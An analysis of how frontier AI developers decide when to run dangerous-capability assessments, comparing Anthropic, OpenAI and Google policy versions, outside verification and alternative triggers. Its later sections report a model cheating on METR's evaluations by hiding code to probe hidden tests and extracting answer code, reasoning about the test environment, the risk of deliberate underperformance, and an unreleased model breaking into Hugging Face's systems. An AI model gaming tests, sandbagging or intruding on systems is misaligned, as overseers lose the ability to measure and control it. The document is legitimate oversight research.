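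Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no preliminary assessment, no comprehensive assessment and no 4x rule. Most of the dates that remain are for publishing. Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months, a public document that sets out what its models can do, what safeguards they have and how much risk remains. It then revised the policy four times in under five months. In version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, Anthropic lists three occasions for publishing an analysis:

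- Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones, as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication.
- When it publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public, it publishes an analysis of that model.
- Within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has analysed, it publishes an analysis of that one too.

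Each Risk Report has to include capability evaluation results for every model it covers, so Anthropic still has to test its models. But it no longer says when in a model's development it will test them. A company could follow these rules by testing a model early in training or shortly before the report comes out.

Anthropic also stopped giving a number for how large a difference matters. In 2024 "notably more capable" meant 4x, which was hard to measure but gave staff a specific figure to discuss. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5's capabilities, without defining the phrase. "Significantly more capable" has no definition either. Two staff members could therefore reach different conclusions from the same scores without either breaking the policy.

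The schedule can leave a long gap before a Risk Report covers a model that falls short of "significantly". Suppose Anthropic starts using a model internally the day after a Risk Report's coverage date, publishes that report 30 days later and publishes the next one six months after that. The model could then go uncovered for about seven months. If effective compute grows 15x a year, one of the rates used earlier, it grows nearly 5x in that time, or about 9x if post-training gains add a further 3x a year. Most people at Anthropic would probably consider that growth significant, in which case one of the other two rules would apply sooner. But that depends on judgement alone, while the old rule also had a fixed limit.

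Version 3.4 also uses a different baseline. Under version 3.0, Anthropic compared a new model with those in the most recent Risk Report. It now compares the model with any whose risks it has analysed publicly, including in a system card, the document that accompanies a release. Under the same policy, Anthropic aims to hold Risk Reports to a higher standard of thoroughness than system cards, so a less thorough analysis can now reset the baseline. Under the 2024 rules, only a comprehensive assessment could do that.

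Anthropic also narrowed the rule for internal models. In version 3.0, the rule covered risks from all the capability thresholds in its recommendations for the industry, including those for chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.4, it covers only misalignment in high-stakes settings and automated research. If an unreleased model became much better at helping to design a pathogen, the 30-day rule would not apply, even though thieves could steal its weights.

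The 30 days also start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, which has no deadline. This matters most if progress speeds up. According to Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تقر في وثيقة الاكتتاب بقربها من الذكاء الاصطناعي المحسِّن لنفسه*, an Arabic-language news report on Anthropic's share offering, the company told investors that it had recognised a large acceleration in its own development only after it happened, and that this could happen again. The company was also considering further changes to the policy to keep people in control of how it develops its most advanced models.

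Anthropic added a requirement that each Risk Report review the company's decisions to deploy internal models between reports and explain whether they still look reasonable. This review could expose a bad decision and improve the next one, but by then staff would already have been using the model for months.

Anthropic has kept to the schedule so far, publishing reports in February and August 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" as a limitation of its misalignment analysis. In 2024, Anthropic's defence of its unmeasured buffer relied on smooth progress. If the company now takes sudden changes seriously, it has a stronger reason to assess models during training than when it dropped its commitment to do so.

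### What is left of effective compute in Anthropic's policy

Effective compute no longer triggers anything in version 3.4. The term still appears in the changelog entry for 2024, and the idea remains in the footnote with the 9x "effective scaleup" illustration described earlier.

Effective compute has also become less central to Anthropic's thresholds for automated research. In 2025, one of these thresholds was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Version 3.0 replaced this with the ability to compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This could mean either faster progress in AI or more productive researchers, and in April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in the models' aggregate capabilities. Compute and algorithmic efficiency are now only an example of how to work out the rate.

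Anthropic had warned that it might replace effective compute with a similar metric, but it chose to time assessments by judgement instead. In the changelog, Anthropic calls version 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to an announcement for the reasoning, but doesn't mention the 4x rule.

### OpenAI's covered deployments

OpenAI removed its 2x clause in April 2025, when it published the second version of its framework. Its rules now apply to what it calls covered deployments. OpenAI defines these as any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing report on safeguards does not already address. It gives four examples:

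- every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally
- any agentic system, even one for internal use, that substantially advances the frontier of capability
- any significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, that makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable
- incremental updates or distilled models "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

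Every covered model goes through automated evaluations before deployment. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the results and can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, has not crossed it, or needs deeper study. Like Anthropic's 2024 procedure, this uses simpler tests to decide when more intensive ones are necessary. But Anthropic compared each model with the last one assessed, whereas OpenAI compares a model's results with scores set in advance, so it does not need to know how much effective compute separates two models.

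For released models, the 2025 framework improves on a compute rule. A rule that counted operations would not have required evaluations of GPT-5, but the framework did because OpenAI planned to release the model.

The current policy is weakest before release. In 2023, OpenAI promised to run evaluations at every doubling of effective compute during training. It now selects a checkpoint to evaluate during development only if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before deployment. OpenAI's rules require stronger security for a model with High capability during development, but the evaluations that would identify such a model normally come just before deployment. OpenAI tries to address this by starting work on safeguards as soon as a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, which also depends on a good forecast.

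The fourth example has a different problem, because someone has to measure an incremental update to find out that it is unexpectedly capable, and OpenAI does not specify how thoroughly it checks updates that it expects to be minor. OpenAI adds in a footnote that a model distilled or fine-tuned from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly. A large increase that OpenAI expected would not fit the example, though it could still count under the general definition. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

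OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that models can now improve without major new training runs. That is a good reason to stop relying on training compute, but it does not explain why OpenAI gave up a minimum frequency altogether, since a fixed schedule is easier to keep when tests take few resources to run. The first six entries in the framework's change log cover topics including thresholds, risk categories and elicitation, but none mentions the 2x clause.

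In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets the new laws in California and the European Union. It requires automated evaluations before deployment and says that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". It uses compute only to decide which models it covers, based on the thresholds in those laws. It refers to "appropriate safety margins" rather than a buffer of a stated size. OpenAI also reports that it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, much as Anthropic undertook to do in 2024. OpenAI (2026) says the older Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, so its 2025 rules on covered deployments still apply.

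OpenAI had expected to update that framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the time it declared Astra Critical two weeks later.

The changes that Axios lists include stronger monitoring throughout development, earlier security and alignment safeguards, and stricter safeguards when OpenAI scales up post-training, but not a new interval between assessments. These changes would make little sense without earlier assessments, though, because OpenAI would have to know what an unfinished model can do to protect it properly. The incident that preceded the announcement also suggests a need for earlier assessments. The model that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company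 that hosts AI models, was unreleased, so a rule tied to release would not have required an assessment of it.

### Google's alert thresholds

Google dropped its 6x and three-month intervals in version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, in February 2025. It instead intended to regularly evaluate its most powerful models and any model that seemed exceptionally more capable than earlier ones. Google sets an alert threshold for each set of early warning evaluations to flag models that might reach a dangerous level before the next round. If progress is too fast for the threshold to give enough warning, Google may test more often or lower the threshold.

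The new wording drops the 2024 rule's figures but keeps its logic, because Google still sets the buffer so that no model should cross it between two assessments. It also lets Google respond when the pace changes, which the fixed 6x interval did not. However, "regularly" could mean every month or every year, and nobody outside Google can tell whether the alert threshold is low enough without knowing when the next round will be.

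Version 3.0, in September 2025, linked assessment more closely to release and kept the alert thresholds. Google conducts a risk assessment when it first deploys a new frontier model externally, and again for later versions that have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. As with OpenAI, the rule covers an update only if someone judges it to be more than a small change.

### Arguments over the rewrites

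Anthropic's main lesson from its first year was that "we needed to incorporate more flexibility into our policies". Its evidence supports flexibility about the content of the tests. A company shouldn't need its board's approval to use a better test. But the tests can be flexible while the interval stays fixed. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic's policy let staff choose the tests but still required testing after a 4x increase or six months.

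Anthropic made a similar argument about time in version 3.4, explaining that the 30-day allowance for coverage dates would make thorough reports easier to write because staff would not have to include very recent developments at short notice. This is reasonable for a document meant to stay useful for several months. However, the newest models, which are likely to be the most capable, are also the most likely to be left out.

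Zach Stein-Perlman's complaints about the 2024 revision, described earlier, were about timing, but the reaction to version 3.0 was mostly about whether Anthropic had broken its word. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, defended the new version in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

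In the comments on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post, one reader recalled private conversations in which Anthropic employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment and invited the reader to hold the company to it. Another noted that Karnofsky had written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. Both comments concern the policy as a whole. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz also thought that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He identified flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle and gave its exact wording less attention than he normally would.

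GovAI took a more favourable view, concluding that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. That is a strong argument about pausing, which could lose a developer its position in the market, but a weaker one about the testing interval. A developer gives up far less by testing a model than by halting it, and the only breach Anthropic reported in the schedule's first year was a three-day delay. Anthropic did have trouble measuring effective compute, but that was a reason to find a better trigger for testing.

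GovAI also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But about a year before Anthropic did so, Google and OpenAI had already dropped the multiples that set the spacing of their assessments.

The table compares the original clauses with their replacements.

| Developer and date | Compute trigger | Time trigger | Other triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
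| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x effective compute, including during training | 3 months | None |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4x effective compute, as a screening test | 6 months of post-training improvements | Decision of the Responsible Scaling Officer; for automated research, ability to do 2–8 hour software tasks |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None | Risk Report every 3–6 months | Release of a "significantly more capable" model; judgement that an internal model poses significantly greater risks |
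| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2x effective compute | None | Major algorithmic breakthrough |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None | None | Covered deployment; a checkpoint during development if forecasts justify it |
| Google, May 2024 | 6x effective compute (aim) | 3 months of fine-tuning progress (aim) | None |
| Google, February 2025 | None | "Regularly" | Exceptional increase in capability; more frequent tests if the buffer is too small |
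| Google, September 2025 | None | None fixed | First external deployment; later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |

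## What outsiders can check

While its fourfold rule was in force, Anthropic announced at least twice that a new model had not reached the threshold: Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. Its policy therefore did not require a full assessment of either model. Anthropic published no calculation in either case, so readers had to trust the result. Readers also have to trust Anthropic under its newer rules, because the company decides whether a model is "significantly more capable" than earlier ones.

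### What a claim about 4x contains

| Part of the claim | Who could check it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of effective compute | Anyone, if the developer publishes all of it | Read the policy. Anthropic named the kinds of test it used but not their weights |
| Reference model | Anyone, if the developer names it | Compare earlier system cards |
| Date of the last assessment | The developer's staff and auditors | Internal records. The public sees only publication dates |
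| Training compute of both models | The developer, and regulators who can demand its records | Logs from the computing cluster. Others can estimate from chips, time and spending |
| Gain in efficiency | The developer, and evaluators who can see its experiments | Comparison runs with old and new methods. Others can only compare test scores |

The definition of effective compute matters even to someone who knows exactly how many operations the developer used. Suppose the last model assessed has 33 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, using 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer kept it small so that it would be cheap to run. It performs about as well as a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, which takes only 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer then uses the same methods to train a model with 300 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens, which takes 10.8 × 10²⁴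 FLOP. If the developer calculates effective compute by multiplying operations by the efficiency of its methods, the new model has 3x the effective compute of the old one, and no assessment is due. If it calculates effective compute from performance, the old model counts as 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the new one has 9x as much.

Anthropic's definitions suggest the performance reading, but Anthropic did not publish a worked example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was faster and cheaper to run than Claude 3 Opus, the last model assessed, so Anthropic may have had to make this kind of comparison.

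Outsiders may not be able to tell when a time limit started. In June 2024, Anthropic's policy had a three-month limit as well as a compute rule. Anthropic had released Claude 3 Opus in March and published its evaluation report on the model in May. The three months had ended by the time Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out if they ran from the March release, but not if they ran from the May report. Anthropic discussed only the compute rule when it explained why a full assessment was unnecessary. The public learned of the one late round of tests only because Anthropic reported it.

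### Estimating training compute from outside

Outsiders can estimate training compute in several ways, and Epoch AI combines them in its public database of models. If a developer has published a model's size and the amount of its training text, outsiders can estimate the number of operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. DeepSeek's V3, the base for its later reasoning model R1, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

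If outsiders know the hardware instead, they can use

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed of a chip × utilization

where utilization is the share of the peak speed that the chips reach in practice. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, and its chips have a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. With a utilization of one third, this gives 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost the same as the count. But the utilization is an assumption, and values between a quarter and a half give anything from 2.5 to 5.0 × 10²⁴.

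Spending is a rougher guide to training compute. A developer that spent $100 million on a training run at $2 per chip-hour would have bought 50 million chip-hours, or about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the same speed and utilization. Reported spending often includes failed runs, experiments and salaries, so this estimate can easily be several times too high.

For most closed models, outsiders lack firm figures for any of these, so Epoch AI relies on press reports, remarks by executives and, in some cases, the model's benchmark scores. It has sorted its estimates into three confidence levels. It gives an estimate a 90% chance of being within about 3x of the true figure in the best group, 10x in the middle group and 30x in the most speculative group.

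Checking a compute multiple takes two such estimates. If each is good to within 3x and the errors are independent, the ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 4.7. A model that seems to have used twice the compute of its predecessor could have used anything from 0.4x to 9.5x. Some of the error cancels if the developer trained both models on the same kind of chips, because a wrong guess about utilization affects both estimates equally. But an outsider with only Epoch AI's best grade of estimate usually can't tell whether a model has passed 4x, even before allowing for better methods.

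Compute estimates based on benchmark scores don't help outsiders tell whether a model used more compute or better methods. They assume a relationship between compute and performance, so a model with better methods appears to have used more compute.

The efficiency gain is even harder to check, because the developer publishes neither its new methods nor the small training runs it uses to measure their effect. Outsiders can only compare the finished models' scores.

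### What the system cards disclosed

Anthropic wrote in its *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* that the model "does not trigger the 4x effective compute threshold", but gave no training compute, loss or efficiency gain for it. It did publish test scores, some of which rose sharply. On Anthropic's own coding test, in which a model has to fix bugs in real open-source software or add features to it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus.

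The formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a rough estimate of what that gain implies. With the formula's average value of k, a rise from 38% to 64% implies less than a 4x increase in effective compute only if scores on the coding test rise with capability at least 4.6 times as steeply as scores on the formula's reference test. The coding test may be that steep, or Anthropic may have improved coding much more than other abilities. Anthropic described the gains in risky fields as consistent with "incremental training and elicitation techniques". But its definition of effective compute at the time included improvements to fine-tuning, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain why the model stayed below the 4x threshold.

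Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet anyway, because it considered regular testing before a release important and still had a lot to learn about how often to test. The UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, tested a nearly final version, and METR did an initial exploration of the model's ability to act on its own. The public therefore had independent evidence about the model's dangerous abilities but none about its effective compute.

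Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 gives a fuller statement, naming Claude Opus 4 as the reference model and reporting that the new model met neither the 4x criterion nor the six-month one. Anyone could check the six-month claim, because Claude Opus 4 had come out in May 2025, less than three months earlier. The addendum again gives no figures for compute or efficiency. Anthropic supported the 4x claim with automated tests, which it described as voluntary.

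The scores mostly fit the claim. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 hacking challenges, and Opus 4 solved 16. The average on a set of difficult programming problems rose from 16.6 to 18.4 out of 42. The score on one long virology task fell from 0.72 to 0.67, and Opus 4.1 did slightly or clearly worse on five of six AI research tasks.

If the hacking test is as steep as the Rosetta Stone reference test, the two extra challenges correspond to a 3.9x increase in effective compute. If it is twice as steep, they correspond to 2.0x. Both figures are below the threshold, but one more solved challenge would have raised the first to 7.7x, so a test with 35 challenges can't show on its own whether the model crossed it. The flat or falling scores on other tests are better evidence that the model was only a small improvement.

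Because the model was below the threshold, Anthropic skipped its most resource-intensive work, running no uplift trials or sessions with expert testers. It also arranged no new tests by government partners, since it considered the improvements incremental. That is sensible if the improvements were incremental, but it excluded some of the people best placed to notice if they were not. In *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, thezvi pointed out that finding the model below the threshold had made the whole system card and testing process optional.

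Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, released two months later, makes no claim about the multiple in its release decision or its account of the policy's evaluations. Anthropic tested whether the model needed the stricter safeguards, and concluded from automated tests that it performed about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, which did not need them. Haiku 4.5 solved 15 of 32 hacking challenges to Sonnet 4's 22, but scored higher on one virology task, 0.76 to 0.60. Anthropic reported results from the highest-scoring of the versions it tested, which included some trained not to refuse.

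This tells readers more about the danger than a statement about 4x alone would have, even though Anthropic again skipped government testing, saying Haiku 4.5 was not a frontier model. It also shows how much the multiple depends on the reference model. Anthropic described large improvements over the previous Haiku, so a comparison with that model might well have exceeded 4x, while a comparison with Sonnet 4 would have given roughly 1x.

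By 2026, Anthropic was publishing claims about how its new models ranked against its others. In May 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model. Anthropic (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Claude Sonnet 5 in June, and added that the model was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation of AI research. Anthropic also wrote that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was not more capable than the company's most advanced models. An outsider with access to both models can check a ranking by running the same tests on each, without knowing how much compute either took. However, when a new model ranks first, the ranking doesn't show how far ahead it is, and that is when the size of the gap matters most.

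OpenAI's clearest statement about compute appeared in a version of its GPT-4.5 system card that leaked before the model's launch in February 2025. That version described the model as "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x", as The Verge reported. The same passage stated that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model. OpenAI removed the passage within hours of the launch, for unclear reasons, according to Fortune (2025).

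If GPT-4.5's 10x gain over GPT-4 refers to algorithmic efficiency, it works out to a little over 3x a year for the two years between the models, close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues. The gain could also mean that GPT-4.5 was ten times cheaper to run, but that is hard to reconcile with its price of $75 per million input tokens, which was higher than GPT-4's at launch. Combined with the roughly tenfold increase in training compute that Epoch AI infers, a 10x gain in algorithmic efficiency would put GPT-4.5 about 100x above GPT-4 in effective compute.

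OpenAI's 2x clause was still in force, so the figure was relevant under its own rule. But readers could not check the figure, because OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, architecture, training data or training methods, as *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* notes. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports extensive evaluations before release and no significant increase in safety risk, so an assessment did take place.

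### Who gains from a low estimate

A developer that uses a compute multiple chooses the definition, the reference model and the estimate, and a low result lets it skip an assessment. A 3% error in the loss can change a multiple by 1.8x, so staff who are short of time can reach a low result without lying, by picking the more convenient of two reasonable methods and believing the answer. An outsider who sees only "below 4x" cannot know whether the estimate was 1.2x or 3.9x, or how many other estimates the developer considered.

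No public evidence shows that Anthropic skewed its estimates, and it ran voluntary tests on both models it placed below the threshold and published the scores. A company trying to hide an increase in capability would have had little reason to do that. Companies also want a new model's gains to look large at launch. Anthropic, for example, presented Claude 3.5 Sonnet as setting new standards in science, reasoning and coding. Outsiders can compare a developer's sales claims with its safety claims about the same model and ask it to explain any difference.

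Developers can reply that publishing the calculation would reveal trade secrets. Competitors can use training compute and test scores to infer how efficient a developer's methods are, and they can tell from a large gain credited to an unnamed method that there is something worth looking for. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic reserves the right to redact technical details of its models and training methods from its Risk Reports for this kind of reason.

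Developers have good reason not to publish everything, but they could disclose much less and still be useful. Saying that a model has between 1x and 2x the effective compute of a named predecessor does not reveal how much compute either one took. Neither does listing the tests behind the estimate and how they were weighted, or giving the date the last assessment ended. Competitors could multiply the ratios published over several generations, but they would still need to know one model's compute to convert the result into operations. DeepSeek published its actual chip-hours, but it had less to protect because it also gives away its model weights.

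### Review by people with access

Outside evaluators can look at confidential material without publishing it. The least intrusive arrangement is for the developer to let them test the model before release, as the UK institute did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They can then check the scores behind a claim and try harder than the developer did to draw out dangerous abilities. They cannot check training compute or efficiency gains unless the developer also shows them its records.

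Anthropic's Risk Reports can go through a more formal review, in which external reviewers receive a version with almost no redactions, judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions, and publish their views. Anthropic requires this review only when a report covers a model that it has concluded meets its threshold for automating AI research, and when the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk themselves. People within Anthropic's governance judge whether both conditions are met, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

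The Trust gained further powers in version 3.2, in April 2026. According to Anthropic, the Trust can now request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there. They also should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income and reputation.

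Reviewers may have no effective compute multiple to check, because the current policy does not require a Risk Report to include one. If a report did include one, reviewers could presumably say that they agreed with it, but they could not publish the evidence. Anthropic forbids them to disclose confidential details "such as model architecture, cost, or size", and most inputs to an estimate of effective compute are details of this kind.

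METR's work gives the best idea of what reviewers with access can achieve. METR publicly disagreed with parts of Anthropic's reasoning about automated research in both 2026 reports, which suggests its reviewers were free to criticize. But Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days of sending reviewers a report, and METR's review of the August report came out on 5 November, more than two months after the report. That was too late to correct the decision under review, though it could still correct the next one.

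The policy also commits Anthropic to hiring a third party about once a year to review whether it followed its main procedures. This reviewer could confirm that a report came out within six months. Under the old rule, a similar reviewer could have confirmed that staff had calculated a multiple, but not that they had calculated it correctly, because the review covers procedure, not substance.

Anthropic's employees are another check on its estimates. At least 200 of them see each Risk Report without redactions, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public, so an employee who knew that an estimate was wrong could report it anonymously or raise it publicly.

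In September 2026, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see when a training run started, how many chips it used and what the comparison runs showed, so in principle they could check every part of a claim about a 4x increase in effective compute. In practice, that depends on whether the companies give them access to the training records and let them publish disagreements.

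METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic, which began before that promise, resembles what the companies have in mind. Press coverage of the study gave the months in which Anthropic finished training its unreleased models. Outsiders rarely learn these dates, which they need to check whether an assessment came on time.

### Regulators and auditors

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which require developers to record the computation and time they used for training. Without a developer's invitation, its AI Office can demand those records and test models itself or appoint experts to do so. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

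The Commission is therefore in a much better position than Epoch AI to check training compute, but its guidelines accept a developer's estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30%. If the figures for two models are off by that much in opposite directions, a reported doubling of training compute could really be an increase of as little as 1.1x or as much as 3.7x. The required records also don't include a figure for algorithmic efficiency, although the Commission could ask for more information. The law protects confidential business information, so the Commission could check a developer's figures without the public learning the result.

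The Commission can also examine the judgements that replaced the multiples. Under the EU's Code of Practice, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its risk report on its most capable models. It can skip an update if a model's capabilities "have not materially changed", or if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. A claim of no material change raises the same difficulty as a claim that a model is below 4x, except that there is no number to dispute. OpenAI makes no firm commitment to outside review, saying only that it "may" seek input from independent experts.

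An Illinois law will add audits from 2028. If the auditors check whether developers follow their own published frameworks, they will have access to internal records that journalists and researchers never see. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer promise to assess their models each time effective compute grows by a set multiple, so the auditors would have no such promise to check unless a developer makes one again.

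## Other ways to decide when to assess

Instead of scheduling assessments by effective compute, a developer can count training operations alone, set fixed dates, or assess each model it deploys. It can also run an automated test that takes few resources often, and begin a full assessment when scores jump. Or it can decide before a training run, based on either a forecast or a safety case, which is a written, evidence-backed argument that the run is safe enough to go ahead.

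### Operations, dates and deployments

Under the simplest rule, a developer assesses its models each time training compute grows by a set factor, and ignores improvements in method. The developer can plan the date of each assessment exactly and show regulators the logs. But o3 and GPT-5 showed that a model can improve greatly while its training compute hardly grows.

Assessing after a smaller increase in training compute would make up for better methods only on average. If training compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, training compute accounts for about 59% of the doublings in effective compute, so a 2.3x increase in training compute would correspond to a 4x increase in effective compute. A developer that spent a year improving its methods without training a larger model would never reach the 2.3x increase.

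A fixed calendar covers gains of every kind, and anyone can check it if the developer publishes the dates. But it works only while research keeps a steady pace, and the pace is changing. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. If effective compute had been growing 15x a year and its growth also became twice as fast, it would grow 225x a year, or 15x in six months instead of 3.9x.

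Assessing more often fixes this problem but takes more time. If each assessment takes a month, a developer that assesses every three months spends a third of its time testing. The developer can also schedule assessments just before a new model is ready, which leaves its strongest model untested for almost the whole interval.

Assessing every release avoids that problem, because the date depends on the model. The developer tests a finished product with its post-training and tools in place, and the public sees the release date. Assessing large internal deployments also matters, because staff may use a model for months before customers do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in new ways that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations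 from what it had seen, and restored limited access only after adding monitoring and other safeguards.

This is a good reason to assess at internal deployment and again a few weeks later, since the first round of tests missed the problem. A deployment rule still doesn't cover a model in training. Someone also has to define "large", because a model that twenty researchers use may be as dangerous as one that a thousand use, especially if the twenty are using it to build its successor.

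A waiting period would give evaluators time to assess a model before companies use it to build the next one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation on risk assessment and outside testing. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Amodei wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and that Anthropic had begun a voluntary wait of 14 days. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed about a month for an assessment, so a thorough one would fit into 60 days but not 14, while METR's eleven-week study would have needed 77 days.

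### Automated tests, and what happens when they run out

An automated test that takes little compute detects gains from reinforcement learning that a loss measurement would miss, and a developer can run it on every checkpoint. But the test has to cover the dangerous ability and be hard enough that better models still score higher.

METR's time horizon is an obvious candidate for such a test, but the best models are close to the limit of what it can measure. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks take a skilled person 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements in that range unreliable. Once a model can do most of the shorter tasks, the estimate depends on its results on the few long ones.

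Cheating makes this worse. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

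| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

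Suppose a developer had promised a full assessment when the horizon passed 20 hours. METR's standard method would have put GPT-5.6 Sol below that threshold, and either of the other methods would have put it well above. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. With the exponents used earlier to relate the time horizon to effective compute, 0.45 to 0.74, that gap corresponds to a compute multiple of about 70x to over 1,000x. Those exponents come from much weaker models, so the conversion is very rough, but no plausible exponent would reduce the uncertainty to a 4x interval.

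METR still judged, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This is a reasonable way for experts to judge one model, but it is no longer an automated test that takes little effort. It would also work poorly for a model that departed from the trend, which is the case an early warning is meant to catch.

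A developer can write harder tasks, but these are expensive because someone should ideally work through each one to measure how long it takes, even if that is 40 hours. Once a model scores above, say, 80% on the automated test, the developer can give every new model a full assessment until a harder test is ready, instead of waiting for further jumps in the score. Without this provision, the rule would stop requiring assessments once scores level off, just when the models are strongest.

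Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. A model that deliberately did badly could stay below any score-based trigger. In September 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers track how often models recognise tests and set limits that block further progress, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

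### Loss as a trigger

Loss does not saturate in the way that a test with a fixed set of questions does. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and agree on limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and its logarithm is the loss. Under his plan, developers would not train past an agreed level until they had better ways to monitor their models. A developer would presumably have to assess a model each time it approached a limit, so the limits would also determine when some assessments took place.

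The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports Pachocki's published figures for loss on OpenAI's main evaluation set, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began to answer long-standing open questions in mathematics. Pachocki expected more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but did not know what they would be, and said that OpenAI might not be testing for them.

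That window is narrow compared with the old intervals. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, a 4x increase in effective compute lowers the loss by 6.7%. A developer that assessed a model at 0.76 would assess the next at 0.71 and the one after at 0.66, so a model could pass through the whole window between assessments. The exponent may differ for current models, but a developer that expects new abilities at a particular loss can schedule an assessment at that loss.

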